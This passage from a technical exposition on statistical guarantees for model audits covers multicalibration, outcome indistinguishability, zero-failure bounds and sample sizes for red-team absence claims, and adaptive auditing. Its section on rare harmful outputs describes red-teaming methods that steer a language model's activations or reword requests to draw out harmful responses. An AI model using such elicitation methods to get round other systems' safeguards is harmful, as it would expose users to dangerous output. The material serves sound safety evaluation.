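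Okoroafor studies a learner that can access the groups only through an empirical-risk oracle. The learner submits a list of people with positive or negative weights, and the oracle returns a group g with the largest weighted sum of g(x). The new algorithm uses order d/ε³ samples and a polynomial number of oracle calls. With unlimited computation, order 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples are enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d = 400 and ε = 0.05 give 3.2 million samples with the oracle and 168,000 with unlimited computation.

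The extra samples are unavoidable for learners that make polynomially many calls, at least when d lies between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. The proof divides the inputs into about 1/ε blocks of about d inputs each. Within a block, the true event rate at each input is a common value plus or minus about ε, with secret signs. The family contains a few groups that match the secret signs, apart from random flips of whole blocks, so a multicalibrated predictor has to get most of the signs right. A learner who saw one of these groups would need few samples to find the signs. But the family also contains exponentially many random decoys. For any query that doesn't already depend on the signs, some decoy scores at least as well as the groups that match them, and the oracle returns the decoy. The learner therefore has to estimate about d/ε signs from data, using about 1/ε² samples for each.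 Because the family depends on the secret signs, the result limits learning through an oracle but doesn't show that any family the learner can write down is hard.

The algorithm's basic output is a randomised predictor, and fixing its random choices can make it miscalibrated. Okoroafor illustrates this with an example from earlier work. Patient a never has the adverse event and patient b always does. The predictor gives a the score 1/3 with probability 2/3 and the score 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for b. Patient b then accounts for one third of the 1/3 scores and two thirds of the 2/3 scores, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital fixes one of these scores for each patient, the calibration error is at least 1/6. If it reports each patient's average score, 4/9 for a and 5/9 for b, the error is 4/9. When the inputs have a computable order, Okoroafor's algorithm can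 produce a deterministic predictor that avoids this problem, but it uses additional data to do so.

### Telling simulated outcomes from real ones

A predictor also defines a simulation, in which each person x has the event with probability p(x). Dwork and colleagues call a predictor outcome indistinguishable if no test in a given class can tell simulated outcomes from real ones. For every test t,

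|Pr[t(x, y) = 1] − Pr[t(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where y is the real outcome and ỹ the simulated one.

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival with one of four levels of access. At the first level, the board sees only patient files and outcomes, and the requirement is essentially that the average prediction be right within every group. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each file, and the requirement is equivalent to multicalibration, up to changes in the classes and the error. At the third, the board can query the predictor on patients it chooses, and at the fourth it can read the code. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions about computation, a predictor may have to be far more complex to pass tests at the third and fourth levels. They treat this as a scientific argument for giving auditors query access as well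 as past predictions.

To audit a given predictor at the lowest level, the auditor estimates how often each test returns 1 on real and on simulated outcomes, and the VC bounds apply to both rates. Learning a predictor that passes takes a different measure of complexity. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, start by rewriting the difference that a test detects between p and the true probabilities p* as

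|E[f(x)·(p(x) − p*(x))]|, where f(x) = Pr[t(x, 1) = 1] − Pr[t(x, 0) = 1].

Changing an outcome from 0 to 1 changes the chance that the test returns 1 by f(x), and the simulation has outcome 1 more often by p(x) − p*(x).

We define the distance between two predictors as the largest difference that any test in the class of tests detects. The metric entropy of a class of predictors at scale ε is the logarithm of the smallest number of predictors such that every predictor in the class is within ε of at least one of them. If the learner knows the input distribution and knows that p* belongs to a certain class of predictors, the metric entropy of that class determines the required sample size up to powers of 1/ε.

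In this setting, the VC dimension of the tests doesn't determine how many samples the learner needs. Suppose every predictor in the class gives probability 0 to each member of the first half of the population and may give any probabilities to members of the second half. A class of tests that can pick out any subset of the first half has the same VC dimension as one that can pick out any subset of the second half. The learner needs no data for the first class of tests, but for the second it has to estimate all the probabilities in the second half.

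The result depends on what the learner knows in advance. Hu and colleagues show that if the input distribution is unknown and p* could be anything, the fat-shattering dimension of the tests determines the sample size, again up to powers of 1/ε. For tests that only mark group membership, this dimension equals the VC dimension at small scales, so an auditor without such knowledge still needs the VC dimension and can't use the metric-entropy result instead.

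The required sample size can also become arbitrarily large if p* lies outside the class and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best predictor in the class. Removing tests can then make the problem harder, because the best predictor may pass the remaining tests much more easily, which raises the standard the learner has to meet.

### Calibration for decisions

People who act on predictions may care less about calibration itself than about the decisions it leads to. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 0.5, but patients with a prediction of 0.45 actually have a risk of 0.75. The doctor would do better to replace 0.45 with 0.75 before deciding. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, measure the most that anyone could gain from such a correction. For a class K of corrections κ, the calibration decision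 loss is the largest value of

E[ℓ(p, y) − ℓ(κ(p), y)]

over all κ in K and all suitably bounded proper losses ℓ. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value.

Each correction κ defines yes-or-no rules of the form "κ(p) is at least 1/2", and d is the VC dimension of the class of these rules. Gopalan and colleagues prove that order d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to distinguish a loss above α from one of at most α − ε. They also prove that any auditor needs at least order √d samples, even to distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from one with a loss above 1/8. These bounds leave a quadratic gap in d, so for d = 10,000 and a fixed ε, the required number of samples is between the order of 100 and the order of 10,000.

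A simple example shows where a square root can come from. Suppose a predictor uses a million different scores, all very close to 1/2 and all equally common. In one world, each person's outcome is a separate coin flip with the stated probability. In another, a single hidden coin flip has already fixed the outcome for everyone with the same score. A sample looks practically the same in both worlds unless some score appears twice. When the sample size is 1,000, the square root of the number of scores, the chance of a repeat is only about 39 per cent.

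Whether an audit is possible depends on which corrections κ are allowed. If κ may only increase with p, as in isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, the rules are simple cut-offs and d = 1. If the predictions that κ raises above any given level always form at most r intervals, d = 2r. But if κ may be any function with slope at most 1, d is infinite and no finite sample is enough, because such a function can cross 1/2 repeatedly by tiny amounts, so its cut-offs can pick out any finite set of predictions. For a similar reason, no finite sample is enough to estimate violation rates over all mixtures when there is no margin. For corrections with slope at most 1, Gopalan and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough if the losses also change only gradually with the prediction. This excludes the doctor's rule, where the decision changes abruptly at 0.5.

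## Rare failures and samples with no failures

Suppose a chatbot handles a million requests a day and gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000 responses, or about 100 times a day. An auditor who estimates the failure rate to within ±0.02 will probably observe a rate near zero. The auditor can then conclude only that the true rate is at most about 2 per cent, which would allow 20,000 dangerous responses a day. To estimate the rate to within half its value, the auditor must set ε = 0.00005, and the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula then requires about 738 million outputs.

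Most of these outputs are unnecessary. The formula has to cover failure rates near one half, where the variance of a test result is 1/4. At a rate of one in 10,000, the variance is about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller.

### Accuracy relative to the rate

The multiplicative Chernoff bound measures the error as a fraction a of the true rate F. Its proof differs from the additive one only in how it treats the exponential moment. Since 1 + x ≤ exp(x) for every x,

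E[exp(λZ₁)] = 1 + F·(exp(λ) − 1) ≤ exp(F·(exp(λ) − 1)).

The remaining steps give Pr[F̂ ≥ (1 + a)F] ≤ exp(nF·(exp(λ) − 1 − λ(1 + a))). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = ln(1 + a), where the exponent is −nF·((1 + a)·ln(1 + a) − a). For a between 0 and 1 this is at most −nFa²/3. A similar calculation covers observed rates that are too low. Blum (2022), in *VC-dimension II*, states the two bounds as

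Pr[F̂ > (1 + a)F] ≤ exp(−nFa²/3) and Pr[F̂ < (1 − a)F] ≤ exp(−nFa²/2).

For F = 0.0001, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, about 443,000 outputs are enough, and they contain about 44 failures on average. These bounds depend on the sample size n only through nF, the expected number of failures, so about 44 expected failures are enough for this relative accuracy, however rare failures are. For 1,000 tests with failure rates of at least 0.0001, the union bound raises the sample size to about 1.27 million.

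The auditor doesn't know F, but can still solve the second inequality for it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

F − F̂ ≤ √(2F·ln(1/δ)/n).

If the sample has no failures, F̂ = 0 and the bound reduces to F ≤ 2·ln(1/δ)/n. For 300 outputs with no failures and δ = 0.05, this gives an upper limit of 2.0 per cent. An exact calculation gives about half that.

### The exact limit for one test

The number of failures k in n independent outputs has a binomial distribution, so the auditor can calculate its probabilities exactly. Clopper and Pearson's upper limit U, published in 1934, is the largest failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ.

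*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that U is valid. If the true rate F is above U, then the chance of k or fewer failures at rate F is below δ. The counts k for which this holds are 0, 1, …, k* for some k*. The chance of observing one of these counts is the chance of k* or fewer failures, which is below δ because k* is one of them. So U is below the true rate in less than a fraction δ of audits.

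With no failures, U solves (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 300 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.99 per cent. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the limit at this δ is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 discussion, in which they stressed that a count of zero doesn't show that the risk is zero.

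The usual normal approximation makes that mistake, because its standard error is 0 when F̂ = 0. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the exact limit in *CORE-RL* for this reason. Their procedure tests control policies that a buyer can query but not inspect. For counts above zero, they compute U as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates limits at 90 per cent confidence. For 300 samples, the limit is 0.8 per cent with no failures, 1.3 per cent with one, 3.1 per cent with five and 5.1 per cent with ten.

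*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that the auditor has to fix n in advance. An auditor can show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent from either 299 outputs with no failures or 473 with at most one. If the auditor starts with 299 and extends the sample to 473 whenever exactly one failure turns up, a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

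No method of choosing samples can do much better than the rule of three without further assumptions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study searches in which a filter has excluded N₀ documents and an auditor wants to show that fewer than m of them are relevant. If the audit is valid and reliably reaches this conclusion when none of them is relevant, the auditor must read on the order of N₀/m excluded documents on average, even when choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. With ε = m/N₀, this is on the order of 1/ε, as in the rule of three.

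### Claiming that a capability is absent

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful output on a benchmark. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts an evaluator needs to keep the chance of such a result below 5 per cent. The number is 299 if the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent and 29,956 if it is 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 0.01 per cent would produce no harmful output on it 81 per cent of the time.

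A result with no failures is even weaker evidence that a model has improved. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of producing no failures. Halving the rate raises that chance only to 77 per cent. Kaur also calculates that detecting a reduction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. By comparison, 299 prompts with no failures are enough to show that one model's rate is below 1 per cent.

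These calculations assume independent prompts and a clear unit of analysis. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact 95 per cent interval is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent of prompts. But the evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, and Kaur notes that a reader can't recover the failure rate per response from the published count.

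Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use a one-sided test for claims of absence. The evaluator sets a threshold p₀, presumes that the model shows the capability at least that often, and rejects this only if the data would be unlikely at p₀. At p₀ = 1 per cent and a significance level of δ = 0.05, the evaluator could run 299 trials and allow no successes, or 628 trials and allow two. A model that succeeds in 0.1 per cent of trials passes the shorter test 74 per cent of the time and the longer one 97 per cent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied such tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

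They also describe a sequential test that needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It tracks the ratio of the results' probability at the threshold rate to their probability at some lower rate. If the threshold is 1 per cent and the lower rate is 0.1 per cent, each trial without success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator declares the capability absent once the ratio falls to 1/20. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance that the ratio ever falls that low is at most 1/20, so the evaluator may check it after every trial. Without any successes the test takes 332 trials, and each success adds about 254. For a model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the test takes about 445 trials on average, 29 per cent fewer than the fixed test's 628.

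Each of these tests covers one capability. To report which of ten capabilities are absent, the evaluator can use the union bound, which raises the requirement from 299 to 528 clean trials per capability. An evaluator who claims only that all ten are absent needs no correction, as with a certificate that requires every test to pass.

### Many tests with no failures

When many tests share one sample, a test with a failure rate above ε passes all n outputs with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nε). By the union bound, the chance that any of N tests does so is at most N·exp(−nε). With probability at least 1 − δ, every test with no observed failures therefore has a true rate of at most

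ln(N/δ)/n.

If 1,000 tests are all clean on 300 outputs, the limit on each test's failure rate is 3.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single test. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 990 outputs. The 3.3 per cent limit applies to whichever tests turn out clean, even if others fail. An auditor who decides beforehand to certify the model only if all 1,000 tests are clean can use the 1 per cent limit with only 300 outputs.

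*ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the correction to choose among 315 rules that decide when to trust an image classifier. Certifying an error rate of 5 per cent with δ = 0.05/315 requires 171 accepted images with no errors. With 250 calibration images, the rules based only on the classifier's confidence accepted 178 and made no errors, which gives an upper limit of 4.80 per cent on the error rate.

The saving is larger for tests written in ordinary language. For 50-token prompts to a judge model, about 11,600 outputs are enough to guarantee that every prompt with no observed failures has a true rate below 5 per cent, whereas two-sided accuracy requires 116,000.

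For an infinite class with VC dimension d, the ghost-sample proof becomes shorter. Suppose some test t has F(t) > ε but no failures on the real sample. If n ≥ 8/ε, the multiplicative bound with a = 1/2 shows that t fails at least nε/2 of the n ghost outputs with probability above one half. Now pair the real and ghost outputs and swap each pair on a coin flip. For a given pattern with M ≥ nε/2 failures, we need the chance that they all land in the ghost sample. If two failures are in the same pair, this is impossible. Otherwise M separate coins must all fall the right way, which has probability 2^(−M) ≤ 2^(−nε/2). The union bound over patterns and the factor of 2 for the ghost sample give

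Pr[some t in T has F(t) > ε but no observed failures] ≤ 2·Π(2n)·2^(−nε/2).

Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, prove the same bound by splitting the 2n outputs at random. Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, states it as a sample size:

n > (2/ε)·log₂(2Π(2n)/δ).

With d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 4,750 outputs are enough, compared with 408,000 for two-sided accuracy. The argument of Leboeuf and colleagues lowers the 4,750 to about 1,850 if the ghost sample is four times as large as the real one.

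With Sauer's lemma, the sample size is of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Chaining removes the factor ln(1/ε) from the two-sided bound, but Blum and Sharma note that it can't be removed from this one if the guarantee must cover every rule with no observed errors. Suppose a model gives one of 1,000 responses with equal probability and each test fails a single response, so that d = 1. If a response is missing from the sample, the test that fails it shows no failures, although its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. About 9,900 outputs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing every response, whereas 2,995 are enough for one response chosen in advance.

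### A bound for both regimes

Few audits of a large class find exactly zero failures on the test of interest. Relative-deviation bounds cover the cases in between. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in T satisfies

F(t) − F̂(t) ≤ 2·√(F(t)·c), where c = (ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n.

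The proof divides the difference between the real and ghost rates by the square root of their average before it applies the coin flips. If a test fails rarely on both samples, few coins matter and the difference varies less, so dividing by the square root puts rare and common failures on the same scale. Solving the inequality for F(t) gives

F(t) ≤ F̂(t) + 2·√(F̂(t)·c) + 4c.

When no failures are observed, only 4c remains, and it shrinks roughly like 1/n. When failures are common, the middle term dominates and shrinks like 1/√n. The table shows upper limits for d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 outputs, alongside the best additive bound from Leboeuf and colleagues' argument.

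| Observed failure rate | Relative-deviation limit | Additive limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 52.7% |

Cortes and colleagues wrote their paper partly because published proofs of such bounds had gaps. Several proofs relied on the fact that a binomial count is at least its mean with probability above one quarter, unless the rate is tiny. Greenberg and Mohri proved this in 2013, about 15 years after Vapnik published the one-sided bound, and Cortes and colleagues describe theirs as the first proof in the machine learning literature.

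### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance directly, so it also works for scores between 0 and 1. Let v be the variance of one result Z. The proof writes exp(x) as 1 + x + x²·g(x), where g(x) = (exp(x) − 1 − x)/x². *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* identifies the fact that g is increasing as the key step. Since Z − F never exceeds 1, g(λ(Z − F)) is at most g(λ). The term x has mean zero, so

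E[exp(λ(Z − F))] ≤ 1 + v·λ²·g(λ) ≤ exp(v·(exp(λ) − 1 − λ)).

For λ below 3, exp(λ) − 1 − λ is at most λ²/(2(1 − λ/3)). Setting λ = ε/(v + ε/3) then gives

Pr[F̂ − F ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−nε²/(2v + 2ε/3)).

For a test with F = 0.01, about 3,400 outputs are enough to estimate F to within ±0.5 percentage points, whereas the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula gives about 73,800.

The auditor usually has to estimate v as well. Maurer and Pontil's empirical version replaces it with the sample variance V̂. For results in an interval of width W, the error is at most

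√(2V̂·ln(4/δ)/n) + 7W·ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For single pass/fail results the exact binomial limit is better. But suppose an auditor runs each of 2,000 prompts several times, and the average results per prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05. The empirical Bernstein bound gives an accuracy of 0.8 percentage points, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.0.

Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, compared Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound on 20 trading policies in a simulated market. They wanted an upper bound on how much any single change of action could improve a policy's stated objective, a trade-off between the mean and variance of final wealth. For each policy they drew 786,432 fresh observations, divided equally among the 24 combinations of time and market state.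 The true value averaged 0.0009. Hoeffding's inequality gave an average bound of 0.036, and the empirical Bernstein bound, combined with an estimate of how quickly the market changes state, gave 0.0049.

Because of that second refinement, the Bernstein bound accounts for only part of the improvement. Tavakoli and colleagues added both refinements after seeing the Hoeffding results, and they describe the comparison as post hoc. More data can't remove all the remaining looseness, because their method gives 0.0013 even with perfect knowledge of the market. This looseness can matter for a decision. If a mandate allows an improvement of at most 0.001, the first policy complies, with a true value of 0.0005, but its bound of 0.0050 is too loose to show this.

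Each guarantee covers one policy fixed before the audit. Splitting δ equally among the 20 policies would widen the underlying confidence intervals by at most about a third.

### Rare harmful outputs from language models

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often random inputs trigger a rare behaviour from estimating how often repeated runs on one query produce it. In the second case, the auditor estimates p(t, x) at a fixed x. Two methods from 2026 use the model's token probabilities to do this with fewer samples.

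Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a prompt. The bound holds with certainty, not just with high probability. They treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If a partial response is already harmful, so is every continuation, and its whole probability counts towards the total. The sum over the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response. They guide the search with a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with harmful text. If the guidance is poor, the bound is lower but still valid.

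In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and a short list of keywords served as the test for failure. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of failure. Direct sampling with the same budget found no failures, and the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2 per cent. Together, the two methods place the probability within a range of five orders of magnitude. These results show that the model can fail but don't establish that failure is rare.

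Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how many failures are missed when each request is tested with a single response. They ran five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

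They then reduced the number of samples by importance sampling, the same reweighting that Wu and colleagues use across environments. The auditor alters the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, draws responses y from this altered model q, and averages

t(x, y)·M(y | x)/q(y | x).

The average has the right mean if q can produce every harmful response that M can. Sampling from q matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples from q were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failure 95 per cent of the time.

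The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², and the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates and found harmful responses sooner, but direct sampling can't check an estimate as small as 5 × 10⁻¹².

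Importance sampling can also miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 0.0001 and in another with probability 0.0009. If the altered model produces the first failure in half of its responses but the second in only one of every 100,000, 500 samples will almost always give an estimate near 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. The auditor can protect against this by drawing a fixed share of whole responses from the original model, which caps the weights and allows the empirical Bernstein bound to be used. But the last term of that bound alone is then larger than the upper limit from a direct sample of the same size with no failures, so the method improves estimates without providing a tighter guarantee of safety.

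Both methods need access to the model's internals. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the unaltered model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. For rare behaviour across inputs, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts cause excessive use of computing resources in 12 models. The estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts, so each one applies only to the distribution assumed.

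### From one prompt to many

Covering more tests on the same prompt takes little extra work. The tree search needs no union bound, because the responses it has found give lower bounds that hold with certainty for every test at once. But those bounds will be close to zero for failures that the search didn't target. For upper limits, the number of tests enters the bound only through a logarithm.

Extra prompts require more sampling because each needs its own outputs. To show that one request has a harm probability below one in 10,000, an auditor needs 29,956 clean responses. To show this for all 313 requests at once and be free to report on any subset, the auditor needs about 87,400 clean responses per request, or about 27 million in total.

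The auditor can make a claim about prompts in general only if the prompts are drawn at random. One output per prompt is again enough for the average failure rate. If 29,956 random prompts produce no failures on one test, the upper limit on the average failure rate is one in 10,000. Applying the same limit to every test with no failures in a class with d = 10 requires about 4.3 million prompts under the bound with 2^(−nε/2), or about 1.7 million with the larger ghost sample.

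A clean sample also bounds the violation rate, even with only one run per prompt, because V(α) ≤ F/α by Markov's inequality. About 300,000 clean outputs, each from a different prompt, show that F is at most 0.001 per cent, so at most 1 per cent of prompts fail at a rate above 1 in 1,000. If prompts are scarce, 473 prompts with 1,000 clean outputs each (473,000 in total) support the same bound on the violation rate.

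## Searching for the worst test and choosing tests along the way

Under uniform convergence, the auditor can pick tests from the declared class by any method, even letting a hostile competitor choose them. The search can take many rounds, with each test depending on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that adaptive choice makes no difference within such a class, because the sample is already large enough for every test in it.

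The guarantee does require the auditor to fix the class, the way of drawing inputs and the sample size before seeing any results.

### How an audit loses the guarantee

Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the auditor records 1,000 yes-or-no features of each answer, such as whether its word count is even. The features are independent of one another and of the errors. For each feature, a test returns 1 if the feature is present in a wrong answer or absent from a right one, so every test has a true rate of 50 per cent. With 2,119 answers, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that all 1,000 observed rates are within five percentage points of 50 per cent.

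The auditor then enlarges the class by building a new test from the results. It reverses every feature that scored below 50 per cent and predicts an error when most of the features point to one. This majority vote is right about 71 per cent of the time on the same 2,119 answers, but only 50 per cent of the time on new ones. After the reversals, each feature matches the errors in about 50.9 per cent of the sampled answers by chance, and the vote adds up 1,000 of these small advantages. Dwork and colleagues cite a 1983 simulation by the statistician David Freedman that demonstrates the same flaw. He selected the variables that looked significant in pure noise, ran a regression on them with the same data, and got apparently significant relationships.

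Choosing inputs based on earlier results can bias even a single test. The uneven model fails 20 per cent of the time on half of all inputs and never on the rest. Suppose an auditor draws inputs at random until one fails, then draws only from the half that contains it. The first failure takes ten outputs on average. After 1,000 outputs, the observed rate will be close to 20 per cent, twice the true average.

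Stopping when the results look good is just as misleading. Suppose a vendor needs 299 outputs with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but restarts the count after every failure and publishes the first run of 299. A model that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time will eventually produce such a run, after about 1,920 outputs on average.

### Fresh samples, short answers and wider classes

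The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for each round. With δ = 0.05 split equally across ten rounds of 1,000 new tests, each round needs about 2,580 outputs at ε = 0.05, for a total of about 25,800.

An auditor can use fewer outputs by exploring freely on one sample and then measuring every test again on a single new one. By then the list of tests is fixed, so the union bound applies, and 2,119 new outputs are enough for 1,000 tests. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, compare this with keeping every answer accurate during the exploration. For T adaptively chosen tests, keeping every answer accurate takes a sample of order √T in the worst case, whereas checking at the end takes one of order ln T.

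If new outputs are scarce, the auditor can limit how much they learn from the old ones. Suppose a colleague holds the sample and says only whether each test's observed rate is above or below some limit. The second test can then depend on one yes-or-no answer, the third on two, and so on, so over 20 rounds the auditor could reach at most 2²⁰ − 1 different tests. A union bound over all of them needs about 3,510 outputs, even if the auditor chooses each test only after seeing the earlier answers. Twenty fresh samples with one test each would need about 26,700 in total. Dwork and colleagues prove the general version, in which k bits of earlier results multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2ᵏ.

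They also describe an algorithm called Thresholdout, which checks results from an exploratory sample against a hidden one. If the two agree, it only confirms this; otherwise it returns a value with added noise. The number of tests it can check grows exponentially with the size n of the hidden sample, provided that no more than about n² of the exploratory results are wrong.

At ε = 0.05, each yes-or-no answer adds about 139 to the number of outputs required. The majority vote depends on 1,000 such answers, one for each feature, so about 139,400 outputs would have been enough to make it reliable. The auditor would have needed the same number to declare all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes at the start. Declaring a wide class in advance therefore takes no more outputs than choosing the test along the way, provided the auditor can foresee what kinds of test might be useful.

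### Betting against the model

Auditors who pay experts to judge each output often want to concentrate on suspected weaknesses and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners commonly use only 10 to 50 cases and choose them as results come in. Such an audit can test whether the model performs poorly on some group of inputs, but it can't estimate an average failure rate.

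The model's hypothesis, as they call it, is that no group making up at least, say, 5 per cent of inputs has a failure rate above a certain limit. Suppose the limit is 15 per cent. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the failure rate is really 35 per cent. Before each draw, the auditor uses all the results so far to pick a group, and then draws a random input from it. A failure multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33, and a pass multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 ≈ 0.76. If the group's true failure rate is 15 per cent, the average factor is

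0.15 · (0.35/0.15) + 0.85 · (0.65/0.85) = 1,

and if the true rate is lower, the average factor is below 1. So if the model's hypothesis is true, no way of picking groups makes the wealth grow on average.

Suppose the auditor stops when the wealth first reaches 20. The average wealth on stopping is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the auditor check the wealth after every output and reject the model's hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the auditor has found a group that fails 35 per cent of the time, rejection takes a little under 30 outputs on average. The auditor doesn't have to declare a class of groups, because each output is a new draw made after the auditor has picked the group.

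A fixed bet on 35 per cent works less well if the group's failure rate is far from that. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor re-estimate the rate before each draw. They also divide the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, so that losses early in the search don't affect later bets.

A second bet determines when the model passes. The auditor tests the hypothesis that, within m outputs, the search will settle on groups that exceed the limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that before output m, no valid test can reject this hypothesis with a probability above the permitted error rate, because the search could still find such groups by output m. From output m onwards, the auditor bets that the chosen groups comply, and the model passes when the wealth from this bet reaches 20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for running two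 tests.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a detected failure. Strictly, it shows only that the auditor picked at least one compliant group after output m. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out weak groups if the auditor's strategy is certain to find one eventually. This result holds only in the limit as the budget grows without bound.

A test of the method used simulated results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The simulated model was right at least 85 per cent of the time in biology and physics but had a weakness in chemistry. An automated auditor that didn't know the questions' subjects retrained small neural networks after every answer to predict where the model would fail. Combining the re-estimated rate with staggered bets detected the weakness most often. Audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance did much worse and often passed the flawed model. An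 auditor that knew the weak group from the start needed only 15 to 25 answers.

The researchers then audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The auditor learned to sample the categories with the lowest agreement most often, without access to the cases' category labels.

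The guarantee requires random draws from large enough groups. If an auditor writes the inputs or generates them with a language model, a detected weakness may affect far less than 5 per cent of real use. A pass then applies only to the mix of inputs the auditor or language model produces.

### A large sample does not make the worst test easy to find

Conjunctions of 100 yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁰⁰ groups. About 91,250 outputs are enough to estimate what share of the population is in each group and fails a given test, with an error of at most two percentage points for every group at once. But checking every group to find the worst one would take about 40 trillion years at a billion groups per second.

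Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for an unfair group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In this problem, a learner receives examples with arbitrary labels. If some rule in a class predicts the labels clearly better than a coin flip, the learner must find a rule that also beats a coin flip. In an audit, the examples are people, the labels are the model's decisions and the rules are groups.

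The connection is simplest when the model approves half the population. Let a group g have population share s and approval rate 1/2 + b, so that its weighted disparity is s·|b|. Predict approval for members of g and rejection for everyone else. This prediction is right for approved members, who are a share s(1/2 + b) of the population, and for rejected non-members, who are a share 1/2 − s(1/2 − b). Its accuracy is therefore

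1/2 + 2sb.

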